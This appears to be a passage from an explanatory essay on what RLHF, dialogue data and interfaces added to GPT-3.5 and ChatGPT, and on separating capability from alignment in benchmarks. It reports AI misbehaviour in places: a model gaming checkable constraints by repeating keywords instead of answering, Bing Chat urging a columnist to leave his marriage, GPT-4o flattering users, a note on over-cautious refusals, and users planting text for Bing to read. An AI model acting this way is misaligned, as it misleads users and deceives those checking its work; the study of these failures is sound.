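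| | 3 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | 0 | 83.1 | 78.4 | 67.2 | 54.9 |
| | 3 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 80.0 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 0 | 50.7 | 61.5 | 62.1 | 66.1 |
| | 3 | 57.0 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 58.5 |

On QQP, the tuned text-davinci-003 scored more than twice as high as the base model, code-davinci-002, when neither was given examples. With three examples in the prompt, nearly all of that advantage disappears. The base model could already spot duplicate questions quite well but often failed to do so without examples, while text-davinci-003 hardly needed them. The part-of-speech results are similar, except that the base model scores slightly higher than text-davinci-003 when given examples.

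Pronouns are an exception. Code-davinci-002 gained about 6 points from three examples but still did worse than all the tuned models. Either tuning improved this ability or three examples were not enough to elicit it.

Ye and colleagues found that davinci, the GPT-3 base model, depended even more on wording. Their prompts normally ended with the word "Answer". When they removed it, davinci stopped producing usable answers on most of the datasets they tried. The word makes an answer the likely continuation, even though it adds nothing to the instruction.

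SQuAD's scoring can penalise a helpful style. It measures word overlap with a short reference answer, but gpt-3.5-turbo tended to reply in complete sentences. Without examples, its replies exactly matched a reference answer 27 percent of the time. With three examples, this rose to 61 percent as the model began to answer with a word or phrase. Ye and colleagues rightly warn that the lower score does not necessarily mean the chat model was bad at reading.

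They conclude that RLHF mainly makes responses more human-like and does not directly improve performance on these tasks. As evidence, they say that text-davinci-003 was comparable to text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse at classifying sentiment and matching sentences by meaning. However, text-davinci-003 scored 18 points higher on QQP, one of their sentence-matching tests, when given no examples (zero-shot). Their summary fits the few-shot results better than the zero-shot ones.

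The base model's scores are also quite uncertain. Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 samples per dataset because OpenAI limited how fast they could send requests. They used up to 1,000 for text-davinci-002 and the full datasets for text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. A score of 80 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between the base model and a tuned one could easily be chance. The 12-point gap between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 on paraphrases is harder to explain by chance.

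Neither pretraining nor tuning made the models much more robust. Ye and colleagues altered the test items, for example by adding a distracting sentence to a SQuAD passage. With three examples in the prompt, every model from text-davinci-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo scored between 19 and 23 points lower on the altered items.

### One attempt or a hundred

Coding is where tuning appears to have helped most. Zheng and colleagues measured it with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes the tests. These are the results on HumanEval:

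| Attempts | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 68.9 | 71.9 | 81.3 | 72.2 |
| 100 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 78.7 |

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 5 percent chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If tuning raises $p$ from 5 to 60 percent, the first-attempt score rises a lot, but the score for 100 attempts hardly changes.

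That is roughly what happened between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Zheng and colleagues interpret it as tuning helping the model solve problems on the first attempt that it could already solve after many attempts. They also count the small drop at 100 attempts, from 91.5 to 89.6 percent, as part of the alignment tax (performance lost to alignment tuning), but that drop is only about three of HumanEval's 164 problems.

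The gain on the first attempt is much larger, but Zheng and colleagues' sampling method probably exaggerates it. They set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, to 0.8. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, which helps when a model gets 100 attempts but lowers its chance of success when it gets only one. Zheng and colleagues found that this drop tends to be larger for base models than for tuned ones, so at a lower temperature code-davinci-002 would probably have done better on its first attempt, and the gap would have been smaller.

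The gain is useful to programmers either way, because most people asking for a function want one that works and may have no tests to pick out a good program from a hundred candidates.

### What OpenAI left unexplained

Text-davinci-003 was tuned with reinforcement learning instead of FeedME, but its tuning data may also have differed from text-davinci-002's. OpenAI wrote in the index that models with the same training method "might be trained on different data", because it generally used the best datasets available at the time. Text-davinci-003 could have had newer demonstrations, more comparisons or a different mix of tasks. Its coding score nearly doubled, but we can't say how much of that was due to reinforcement learning without knowing how much code was in its tuning data.

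The origin of code-davinci-002 is also unclear. Zheng and colleagues call it a brand new base model, while Ye and colleagues call it a descendant of GPT-3. Ye and colleagues draw the link between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as a dashed line because OpenAI's documentation does not explain how the training of the two differed.

Even the size of gpt-3.5-turbo is uncertain. OpenAI priced it at a tenth of text-davinci-003, and both groups of researchers suspected that it was a smaller model. If they were right, its lower score at 100 attempts may be due more to its size than to its tuning for chat. A smaller size would also make its 19-point lead over text-davinci-003 on school mathematics more surprising, and OpenAI did not explain that lead either.

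The name gpt-3.5-turbo also covers several models. Between the March and June 2023 versions, the score on HumanEval rose from 53.9 to 80.0, while the score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 33.4 to 20.4. A claim about "GPT-3.5" may therefore be true of only some versions. OpenAI had already scheduled the older models for shutdown when Zheng and colleagues ran their tests, which limits what anyone can now learn by retesting them.

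## What did ChatGPT add to GPT-3.5?

ChatGPT was a tuned GPT-3.5 model on a web page where anyone could talk to it for free. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 with little publicity. Some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Others bet on how many people would use it in the first week. According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president tweeted that it reached a million users within five days. After two months, it had more than 30 million.

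The employees who guessed so low were used to these models, while most of the public had never tried one. For a new user, ChatGPT differed from the GPT-3 of 2020 in its base model, training data, training method, interface and price. People still disagree about which difference mattered most and whether OpenAI had made a better-aligned model or mainly a better product.

### Training on conversations

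In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT. The two models had the same training stages, but ChatGPT's trainers worked with conversations.

For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. For instance, the teacher's request to shorten a letter would become a two-message conversation in which she sends the instruction and the letter, and the assistant replies with the shortened version.

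To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers chat with the chatbot. It picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives to it, and had trainers rank them. It then tuned the chatbot with PPO, the algorithm it had used for InstructGPT, and repeated the process several times. OpenAI didn't say in the post how many trainers took part or how many conversations they wrote.

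Rankings from the middle of a conversation can train a model to take earlier messages into account. Suppose the short letter leaves out the consent deadline, and the teacher writes back that parents need to know when to return the form. The best reply adds the deadline and still keeps the letter under 60 words, even though she didn't repeat that limit. A trainer who has read the whole conversation will probably prefer that reply. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on less of this kind of data, since only about 8 percent of the customer prompts used for it were chat.

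John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, described another advantage of the chat format in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Labelers for the earlier models had to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which he called a poorly defined task that confused both the labelers and the model. With chat, he said, people had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like, which gave the model a more coherent personality and made sensible behaviour easier to achieve. If he is right, as is plausible, the dialogue format improved the training data as well as the product. But the launch post doesn't give the rate at which ChatGPT's trainers agreed with each other, so we can't compare it with the 73 percent for InstructGPT's labelers.

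### The limits OpenAI admitted

OpenAI listed these problems in the launch post:

- ChatGPT sometimes writes answers that sound plausible but are wrong or nonsensical.
- It may claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing.
- It is often too wordy and overuses certain phrases, such as the statement that it is a language model trained by OpenAI.
- It usually guesses what the user meant by an ambiguous request, when ideally it would ask.
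- It sometimes carries out harmful instructions or shows bias, and OpenAI expected its separate filter for unsafe content to make mistakes in both directions.

OpenAI explained why ChatGPT's wrong answers are hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Supervised training is also flawed because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while a demonstration reflects what the trainer knows. If a trainer names the capital of a small country and the model doesn't know it, the model learns to guess confidently. If the trainer writes "I don't know" when the model does know, it learns to withhold the answer.

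ChatGPT's wordiness came partly from trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. The model learned this preference and gave users longer answers than they wanted.

The habit of guessing may also come from the way OpenAI collected rankings. A clarifying question improves the model's next reply, but trainers ranked alternative versions of a single message, so a good guess at what the user meant might well have looked more helpful than a question. OpenAI did not offer this explanation, though it fits the procedure described in the post.

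In the first sample conversation in the post, ChatGPT does better on this point but then gives advice that is plausible and wrong. A user pastes some code in the language Go and asks how to fix it. ChatGPT asks what the code is supposed to do and whether there is more of it, as OpenAI wanted. The user replies that an error never surfaces and that something may be wrong with the channel, which Go uses to pass values between parts of a program. ChatGPT then suggests that the channel is never closed and recommends adding a line to close it. But the pasted code already closes the channel when the function ends, and closing a Go channel twice crashes the program.

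In another sample, InstructGPT and ChatGPT were asked to tell the user about when Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to visit. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then imagined the visit anyway. InstructGPT followed the instruction, but ChatGPT's reply is better because it suits both a user who wants some fun and one who has the date wrong. This is again a single example that OpenAI chose.

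### What the makers said in March 2023

Heaven (2023) interviewed four people at OpenAI for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in MIT Technology Review. Schulman said that the models' raw technical capabilities, as measured by standard benchmarks, did not "differ substantially", but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Leike said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI had before, and that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. He thought the change was that OpenAI had made it "more aligned with what humans want to do with it".

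The benchmark results of Zheng and colleagues fit Schulman's statement only loosely. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model from March 2023, rather than the model OpenAI launched in November 2022. Gpt-3.5-turbo scored close to text-davinci-003 on exam questions but well above it on school mathematics.

In his explanation, Leike mentioned that ChatGPT talks in dialogue, has an accessible chat interface, and tries to be helpful. Only the last of these is intent alignment in Christiano's sense. A chat interface makes a model easier to use without changing what the model is trying to do.

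Schulman said that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent" and that users can get what they want by going back and forth. Inferring intent more readily could be a gain in capability or alignment, depending on whether GPT-3.5 could already work out what users meant when prompted well. Ordinary benchmarks might not measure this. A user's ability to correct the model is separate, because a model that guesses badly at first can still end up giving the user what they want.

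Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the team had not thought of ChatGPT as a completely new risk, partly because GPT-3.5 was already in use and produced the same kinds of unwanted output. The interviewees had reason to play down new capabilities, because launching a much more capable ChatGPT without new precautions would have been harder to defend. But companies don't usually understate how advanced a hit product is, which makes the testimony somewhat more believable.

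OpenAI had listed the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" among the flaws. Leike said nobody explicitly put it into the training, but human raters ranked it highly. Agarwal thought the raters had come to prefer responses in which the model did not pretend to be something it wasn't. That preference is sensible, but training on it made the model repeat the phrase far too often.

### Which InstructGPT?

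Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that OpenAI had fine-tuned it from the same language model as InstructGPT. Heaven's article says InstructGPT, released in January 2022, was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, but Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 for the InstructGPT paper.

The conflict probably arose because OpenAI also used the name InstructGPT for the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-002. Fedus was right if he meant that model or its successor. The article's date of January 2022 still looks wrong, because that is when OpenAI announced the GPT-3 version.

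The claim that capabilities hardly changed is believable if Schulman was comparing ChatGPT with the tuned GPT-3.5 models already in the API. It would be much less believable if he was comparing it with the models in the paper, which had a much weaker base model. Fedus said that the added conversational data had a big positive effect, but this makes sense as a claim about tuning only if the base model stayed the same.

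### Christiano and Habryka on the value of RLHF

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Some people concerned about AI safety had argued that RLHF hastened progress towards dangerous AI systems by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied in January 2023 that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation learning (supervised training on good examples) worked nearly as well and other improvised techniques could fix many of the obvious problems.

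Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, said in the comments that he was very confused by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to it. He guessed that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and so had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of research investment.

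Habryka was wrong that little else had changed. Christiano pointed to significant capability gains between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the benchmark results for the two base models support him. He also thought some other differences mattered much more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, while the earlier models were meant for developers, and had made it much easier to try. People also had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so they were surprised when they tried ChatGPT. The low bets inside OpenAI fit this last point quite well.

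Christiano expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF, and Habryka thought this was probably the crux of their disagreement. Habryka argued that RLHF is more flexible and that good supervised data would have been much harder to produce. He also thought supervised training would have given OpenAI less control over details such as whether the model made controversial statements. He considered such statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, while Christiano thought the biggest problem was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

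Khaleej Times mentions that Meta's BlenderBot flopped months before ChatGPT came out, and that Meta pulled another language model, Galactica, after three days. These systems differed from ChatGPT in both their base models and their tuning, so their failure doesn't settle what ChatGPT added to GPT-3.5.

The comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 is more useful, because both belong to the GPT-3.5 series and OpenAI used RLHF only on the second. Christiano cited head-to-head comparisons that suggested real but modest effects. Zheng and colleagues' results support this for exam questions but not for coding. However, OpenAI may have changed the tuning data as well as the method.

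Schulman's 2024 interview with Patel supports parts of both positions. He thought someone who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have made something decently close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. But they would have needed several rounds of training in which people edited the model's own outputs, rather than a single round on purely human-written data. He said this process looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. He also thought an instruction-following model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT would have come decently close if someone had given it a chat interface. That model was good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and its own limits.

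### Average replies and bad ones

RLHF may reduce the number of very bad responses even if it adds little to the quality of an average one. One commenter on Christiano's post suggested this, but called it an uninformed guess. Another argued that benchmark scores on ordinary tasks may be weak evidence of how a model behaves when people try to abuse it.

This matters a lot for a public chatbot. Suppose one reply in a thousand is bad enough to embarrass the company. A benchmark with a few hundred questions might miss the problem, but ChatGPT was getting roughly 5 million visits a day by early 2023, so even one reply per visit would produce 5,000 such replies a day. OpenAI's earlier customers were mostly developers, and a developer who generates five answers and uses the best one has much less to worry about.

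How the two methods work also gives some reason to expect this, since RLHF uses bad responses as well as good ones. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, supervised tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, while preference tuning compares whole responses.

The argument about money was partly a misunderstanding. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, using a much broader definition than Christiano had assumed. Christiano then said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2 to 5 percent. But that estimate was for the whole product, and he never agreed that RLHF was responsible for most of it. They also still disagreed about how much later artificial general intelligence would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and Habryka's figure was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

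Both sides can accept that RLHF improved alignment in the narrow sense. Christiano said that RLHF affects dangerous capabilities indirectly, by making AI systems more useful, and Habryka was worried about that effect. A model that does what users want is easier to sell, so the same change can improve both alignment and sales.

### What Bing Chat adds to the evidence

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Within days, users were calling it unhinged and argumentative (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*). It tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

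Habryka saw this as new evidence for his side. He believed that Microsoft had used the next best technique after RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable". He relied on a hypothesis from the writer Gwern Branwen, made in a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, that the chatbot was a version of GPT-4 without RLHF training. In Gwern's account, Microsoft had rushed its development and fine-tuned it on sample dialogues, and search results inserted into the prompt made its behaviour even less predictable. He later added that the part about GPT-4 and RLHF had been confirmed.

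If Gwern was right, Bing Chat shows that a stronger base model and a chat interface are not enough to make a well-behaved assistant, which counts against explaining ChatGPT by those two things alone. But it doesn't show that RLHF was necessary, because Microsoft may have done the supervised tuning badly. One commenter on Christiano's post noted that Bing Chat repeated itself a lot, which text-davinci-002 did not do even though OpenAI had trained it without RLHF. Habryka found poor tuning a plausible explanation but was somewhat sceptical, and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

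There are other possible explanations. The original post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, suggested that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models. Some users were also planting text on web pages for the chatbot to find, and ChatGPT did not search the web at the time. According to press accounts of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. The warning suggests that OpenAI thought more training would help, but we can't tell from it which method would have been needed.

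Microsoft first responded by limiting the number of messages in a conversation and in a day, as Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* describes, and later relaxed the limits. Those initial limits didn't test Habryka's prediction. Since Microsoft kept Bing Chat going, "economically unviable" seems too strong a description, though it is fair to call the early version unfit for release.

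### How to separate the effects

To find out what each change contributed, researchers would have to make one change at a time. The last column of this table lists the closest comparison available among the historical models.

| Possible cause | Comparison needed | Closest available |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 bases, both with ChatGPT's tuning | The two base models, untuned |
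| Dialogue data | One base with RLHF, tuned on single requests or on conversations | text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT |
| RLHF | One base and one set of trainers, with RLHF or several rounds of supervised tuning | text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 |
| Chat interface | One model, with users assigned at random to a chat page or a plain text box | ChatGPT and the API's Playground |
| Free access | One model on one page, free for some users and paid for others | ChatGPT and the paid API |

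The rows for dialogue data, interface and free access all rely on nearly the same comparison. Text-davinci-003 came out a few days before ChatGPT and drew far less public attention, which suggests that RLHF on a GPT-3.5 model was not enough to produce a hit. But ChatGPT differed from text-davinci-003 in all three respects, so the comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

Personal impressions help little here, as the conflicting comments on Christiano's post show. One person thought most of the excitement came from an interface that was free and easy to use. Another had tried conversing with text-davinci-002, was unimpressed, and felt on launch day that ChatGPT was qualitatively better. A third considered ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying.

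The answer would also depend on what the researchers measured. They could assess alignment by asking users in a blind test whether they got what they wanted, and by counting bad replies when people tried to provoke them. They could assess the product by counting how many users came back. Free access might explain most of the return visits without explaining any difference in alignment.

Finally, it may not be possible to divide ChatGPT's success into shares for each cause. Christiano objected that if every development had as large an effect as Habryka claimed for ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment. Another commenter replied that effects can correctly add up to more than the total. If a company would fail without either of its two founders, each founder's contribution is the whole value of the company, and the two contributions add up to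 twice that value. The same could be true of ChatGPT. If few people would have paid for a chatbot, and few would have kept using a free one that gave hostile replies, then the price and the tuning were each responsible for most of its success.

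## How can the three be measured apart?

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 tasks right when researchers simply ask it to do them. With the best prompt they can find and some light tuning, it gets those 50 and another 30 right. It can already do those 30, so getting it to do them when simply asked doesn't require teaching it anything new. As far as the researchers can tell, it can't do the other 20.

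The researchers then try two improvements, with these imaginary results:

| Model | Right when plainly asked | Right at best | Can do but doesn't | Can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Same base model, more instruction tuning | 72 | 80 | 8 | 20 |
| Better base model, same tuning as the original | 55 | 90 | 35 | 10 |

Instruction tuning added no capability, though someone who saw only the scores for plain requests would think it had added the most. The better base model can do 10 more tasks, but people who make plain requests would see an improvement of only 5.

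The 80 could be too low or too high. A better prompt might get the model to solve a few more tasks. But if the researchers try 50 prompts on the same 100 tasks and keep the highest score, part of that score is luck. They should choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report the result on another. Even then, with only 100 tasks, a difference of a few points could be chance.

The gap of 30 may also have several causes. Reading the responses might show that 12 contain the right answer in a form the marking program didn't recognise, which is at least partly a fault of the test. In another 10, the model may have done a different task from the one in the prompt, which is a failure to follow instructions. In the remaining 8, it may have attempted the right task but answered worse than it could. These 8 would count as misalignment under the Codex test only if the model could also identify which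 answer the user wanted.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers usually measure capability using questions with known answers or programming problems with automatic tests. These scores depend on the prompt and the answer format, but not on a judge's taste.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested a small chat model, Llama-3.2-1B, on ARC, a set of school science questions that typically have four options. It got 19.3 percent right, worse than guessing. After they tuned it on 2,201 of these questions, each with a one-letter answer, it got 68.6 percent. The model probably already knew many of the answers but didn't give them in the form the marking program looked for, since it can hardly have learned that much science from so few letters. The first score is therefore a poor measure of what the model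 knew, though it does show that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

Benchmarks also become less informative when the best models all get similar scores, because a one-point lead may not reflect a real difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had this problem to a high or very high degree. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

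### Constraints that a program can check

Researchers can measure instruction following without a human judge by using instructions that a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of this kind called IFEval. It includes 25 types of instruction, such as using at least a given number of words, including a keyword, or avoiding commas. It leaves out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because people would disagree about whether a response complied.

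They made the prompts by adding one to three of these instructions to each basic request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked and edited the prompts by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

Even a simple automatic check can fail a response that followed the instruction. If a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a program that looks for the exact text may not find it. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported a strict score and a loose one. The loose score also accepts a response if it passes after the program removes formatting marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. This can count real failures as passes, since removing a line may bring an overlong response under its word limit. In 2023, GPT-4 met every instruction in 76.9 percent of the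 prompts by the strict score and 79.3 percent by the loose one.

IFEval checks only whether a response meets constraints such as a word limit. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words, so a short response would pass even if it named the wrong person. This keeps factual knowledge out of the score, but other capabilities still affect it. For example, a model may understand an instruction to use a letter a certain number of times but be unable to count.

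Training on the constraints a benchmark tests also raises the score. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80 percent on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could also follow unfamiliar constraints. They wrote 58 new ones, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to prompts from real users. On this benchmark, IFBench, leading models of the time such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent. Overfitting plausibly explains much of the drop, because developers were known to generate training data from IFEval's own list of constraints. The new constraints may also be harder, which would explain some of it.

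### A model that met the constraints and ignored the question

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models to do better at this. They used reinforcement learning in which a program checked each response and rewarded the model for meeting the constraints, with no reward model involved. The training constraints included IFEval's 25 types but none of IFBench's. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization:

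| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Constraints used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | New constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Which response a model acting as judge prefers | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 68.7 | 68.9 |

Instruction following, as these benchmarks measure it, improved a lot. Capability hardly changed, and the preference score fell by more than a third.

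One of their examples helps explain the fall. The prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also asked for at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, several keywords, and the word "interview" at least five times. The model kept repeating the required words in bold and didn't answer the question. A program that checks only the constraints can reward this response, even though nobody would want it.

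Pyatkin and colleagues then changed the reward so that a response that met the constraints earned more if a reward model also scored it highly, and less if it didn't. The preference score recovered most of its loss, rising to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30, erasing most of the gain on new constraints.

Gains in other areas don't necessarily make a model better at following constraints. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared methods for selecting the best examples from a tuning dataset. The selected examples improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but models tuned on the full dataset did better on IFEval, which tests whether models follow constraints.

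### Twelve constraints at once

Real requests often come with more than three constraints. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, all of which a program could check. One sample prompt asks for a three-paragraph essay on renewable energy that includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind", avoids the letter "e" and has no word longer than eight letters.

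GPT-5.5 did best, meeting 79.8 percent of all constraints and every constraint in 64.2 percent of prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, with 67.0 and 49.6 percent. The share of prompts in which GPT-5.5 met every constraint fell below half at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, it fell below half at three or fewer.

Vasileva found that failing one constraint made a model only slightly more likely to fail another. If failures are independent and a model meets each constraint with probability $p$, it meets all $k$ with probability $p^k$. At $p = 0.9$, the chance of meeting all of seven constraints is about 48 percent. The formula doesn't work for averages over all the models. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7 percent on average, which would put the rate of meeting all eight below 0.1 percent, but the actual rate was 5.7 percent. The strongest models probably account for most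 of those successes.

Her program also gives partial credit, which helps separate misunderstanding from inability. A 48-word response to a request for 50 words fails but gets a partial score of about 0.96, so the model evidently understood the request. The gap between partial scores and pass rates was larger for the constraints on which performance fell most as more were added. Most of these were constraints that a model has to keep track of throughout the response.

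Prompting brought out little hidden ability. Asking models to plan first made no difference, and letting them correct themselves or try five times changed the number of constraints at which performance collapsed by only one or two. This suggests that the failures are mostly limits of capability rather than neglect of the instructions. Light tuning might bring out more ability, but Vasileva didn't test that.

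Formatting affected these scores too. Vasileva's program scored only the text inside a pair of answer tags, or the whole response if the tags were missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags 47 percent of the time, so the program may often have checked the model's reasoning against constraints meant for the answer. Vasileva reasonably counts missing tags as a failure to follow instructions, but they also make the scores for the other constraints harder to interpret.

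### The separate questions for InstructGPT's labelers

A program can't tell whether a story suits the person who asked for it. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers give each response a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answer 11 yes-or-no questions. Three of these correspond to different ways a response can fail:

- Did the response fail to attempt the correct task?
- Did it satisfy the constraints in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs?
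- Did it make up information, on tasks where everything should come from the prompt?

InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on all three. Ouyang and colleagues combined the results for the three model sizes because they had too few ratings to report each size reliably. Most of the other problems they asked about, such as violent content, were too rare to show significant differences.

The separate answers were useful because they sometimes differed from overall preference. For example, the supervised models made up information less often than InstructGPT, but labelers liked their outputs less.

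These questions still overlap. If GPT-3 responds to a request for two paragraphs with a list of more requests, it fails the task and probably also the length constraint. Checking constraints only in responses that attempted the right task would avoid penalising the same mistake twice.

A response can also pass all three questions and still not serve the user, like the teacher's 52-word letter, which left out the consent deadline. Only the overall quality score could reflect this, and only if the labeler noticed. Ouyang and colleagues also asked whether responses were potentially harmful, but later dropped the question because labelers had to speculate too much about how people would use the responses.

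### What else a preference vote rewards

Asking people which response they prefer is the most direct way to find out whether a model did what they wanted. On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The person who made the request also judges the answers, so nobody has to guess what they meant.

However, people can prefer a response for reasons that have little to do with their request. It may be longer, have neater headings or sound more confident. It may also agree with their opinions or praise their work. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users in this way. Voters often can't check the facts, so a confident mistake may beat a cautious correct answer.

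Length is the easiest of these to correct for, because a program can count words. A simple version of the correction assumes that the chance of model A's response beating model B's is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(q + \lambda d)$$

where $d$ is how much longer A's response is, $\lambda$ is the effect of length on the judge, $q$ is how much the judge prefers A's responses at equal length, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in InstructGPT's reward model. The difference in length varies from prompt to prompt, so researchers can estimate $q$ and $\lambda$ from many comparisons and then calculate the result with $d$ set to zero.

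Suppose A's responses are typically one unit longer, and the estimates are $q = 0.12$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. A wins about 65 percent of typical comparisons, since $\sigma(0.62) \approx 0.65$. At equal length it would win only about 53 percent, so most of its lead comes from length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects for length on the same principle, with an additional term for the difficulty of each instruction.

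The correction treats any preference for longer responses as a bias. If longer letters tend to win because they include the consent deadline, the correction removes some of the credit they deserve. It also doesn't adjust for style or flattery. Researchers could add terms for headings and bold text, but flattery is harder to count, so they can test for it separately by telling a model which answer the user prefers and measuring how often the model repeats that answer.

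### Do alignment tests just measure capability?

People also prefer correct and well-reasoned answers, so capability affects their votes. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on this and other tests of alignment and safety track capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. This gives a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis then finds the weights $v$ for which the weighted sums $Bv$ differ most between models. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score. This single number captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the table.

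Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100 percent if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −100 percent if the order is reversed. A higher score always means safer here:

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
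| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good replies in 80 short conversations, judged by a model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

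For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that preference tests largely measure capability, and that many distinctions between alignment and capability are "distinctions without a difference".

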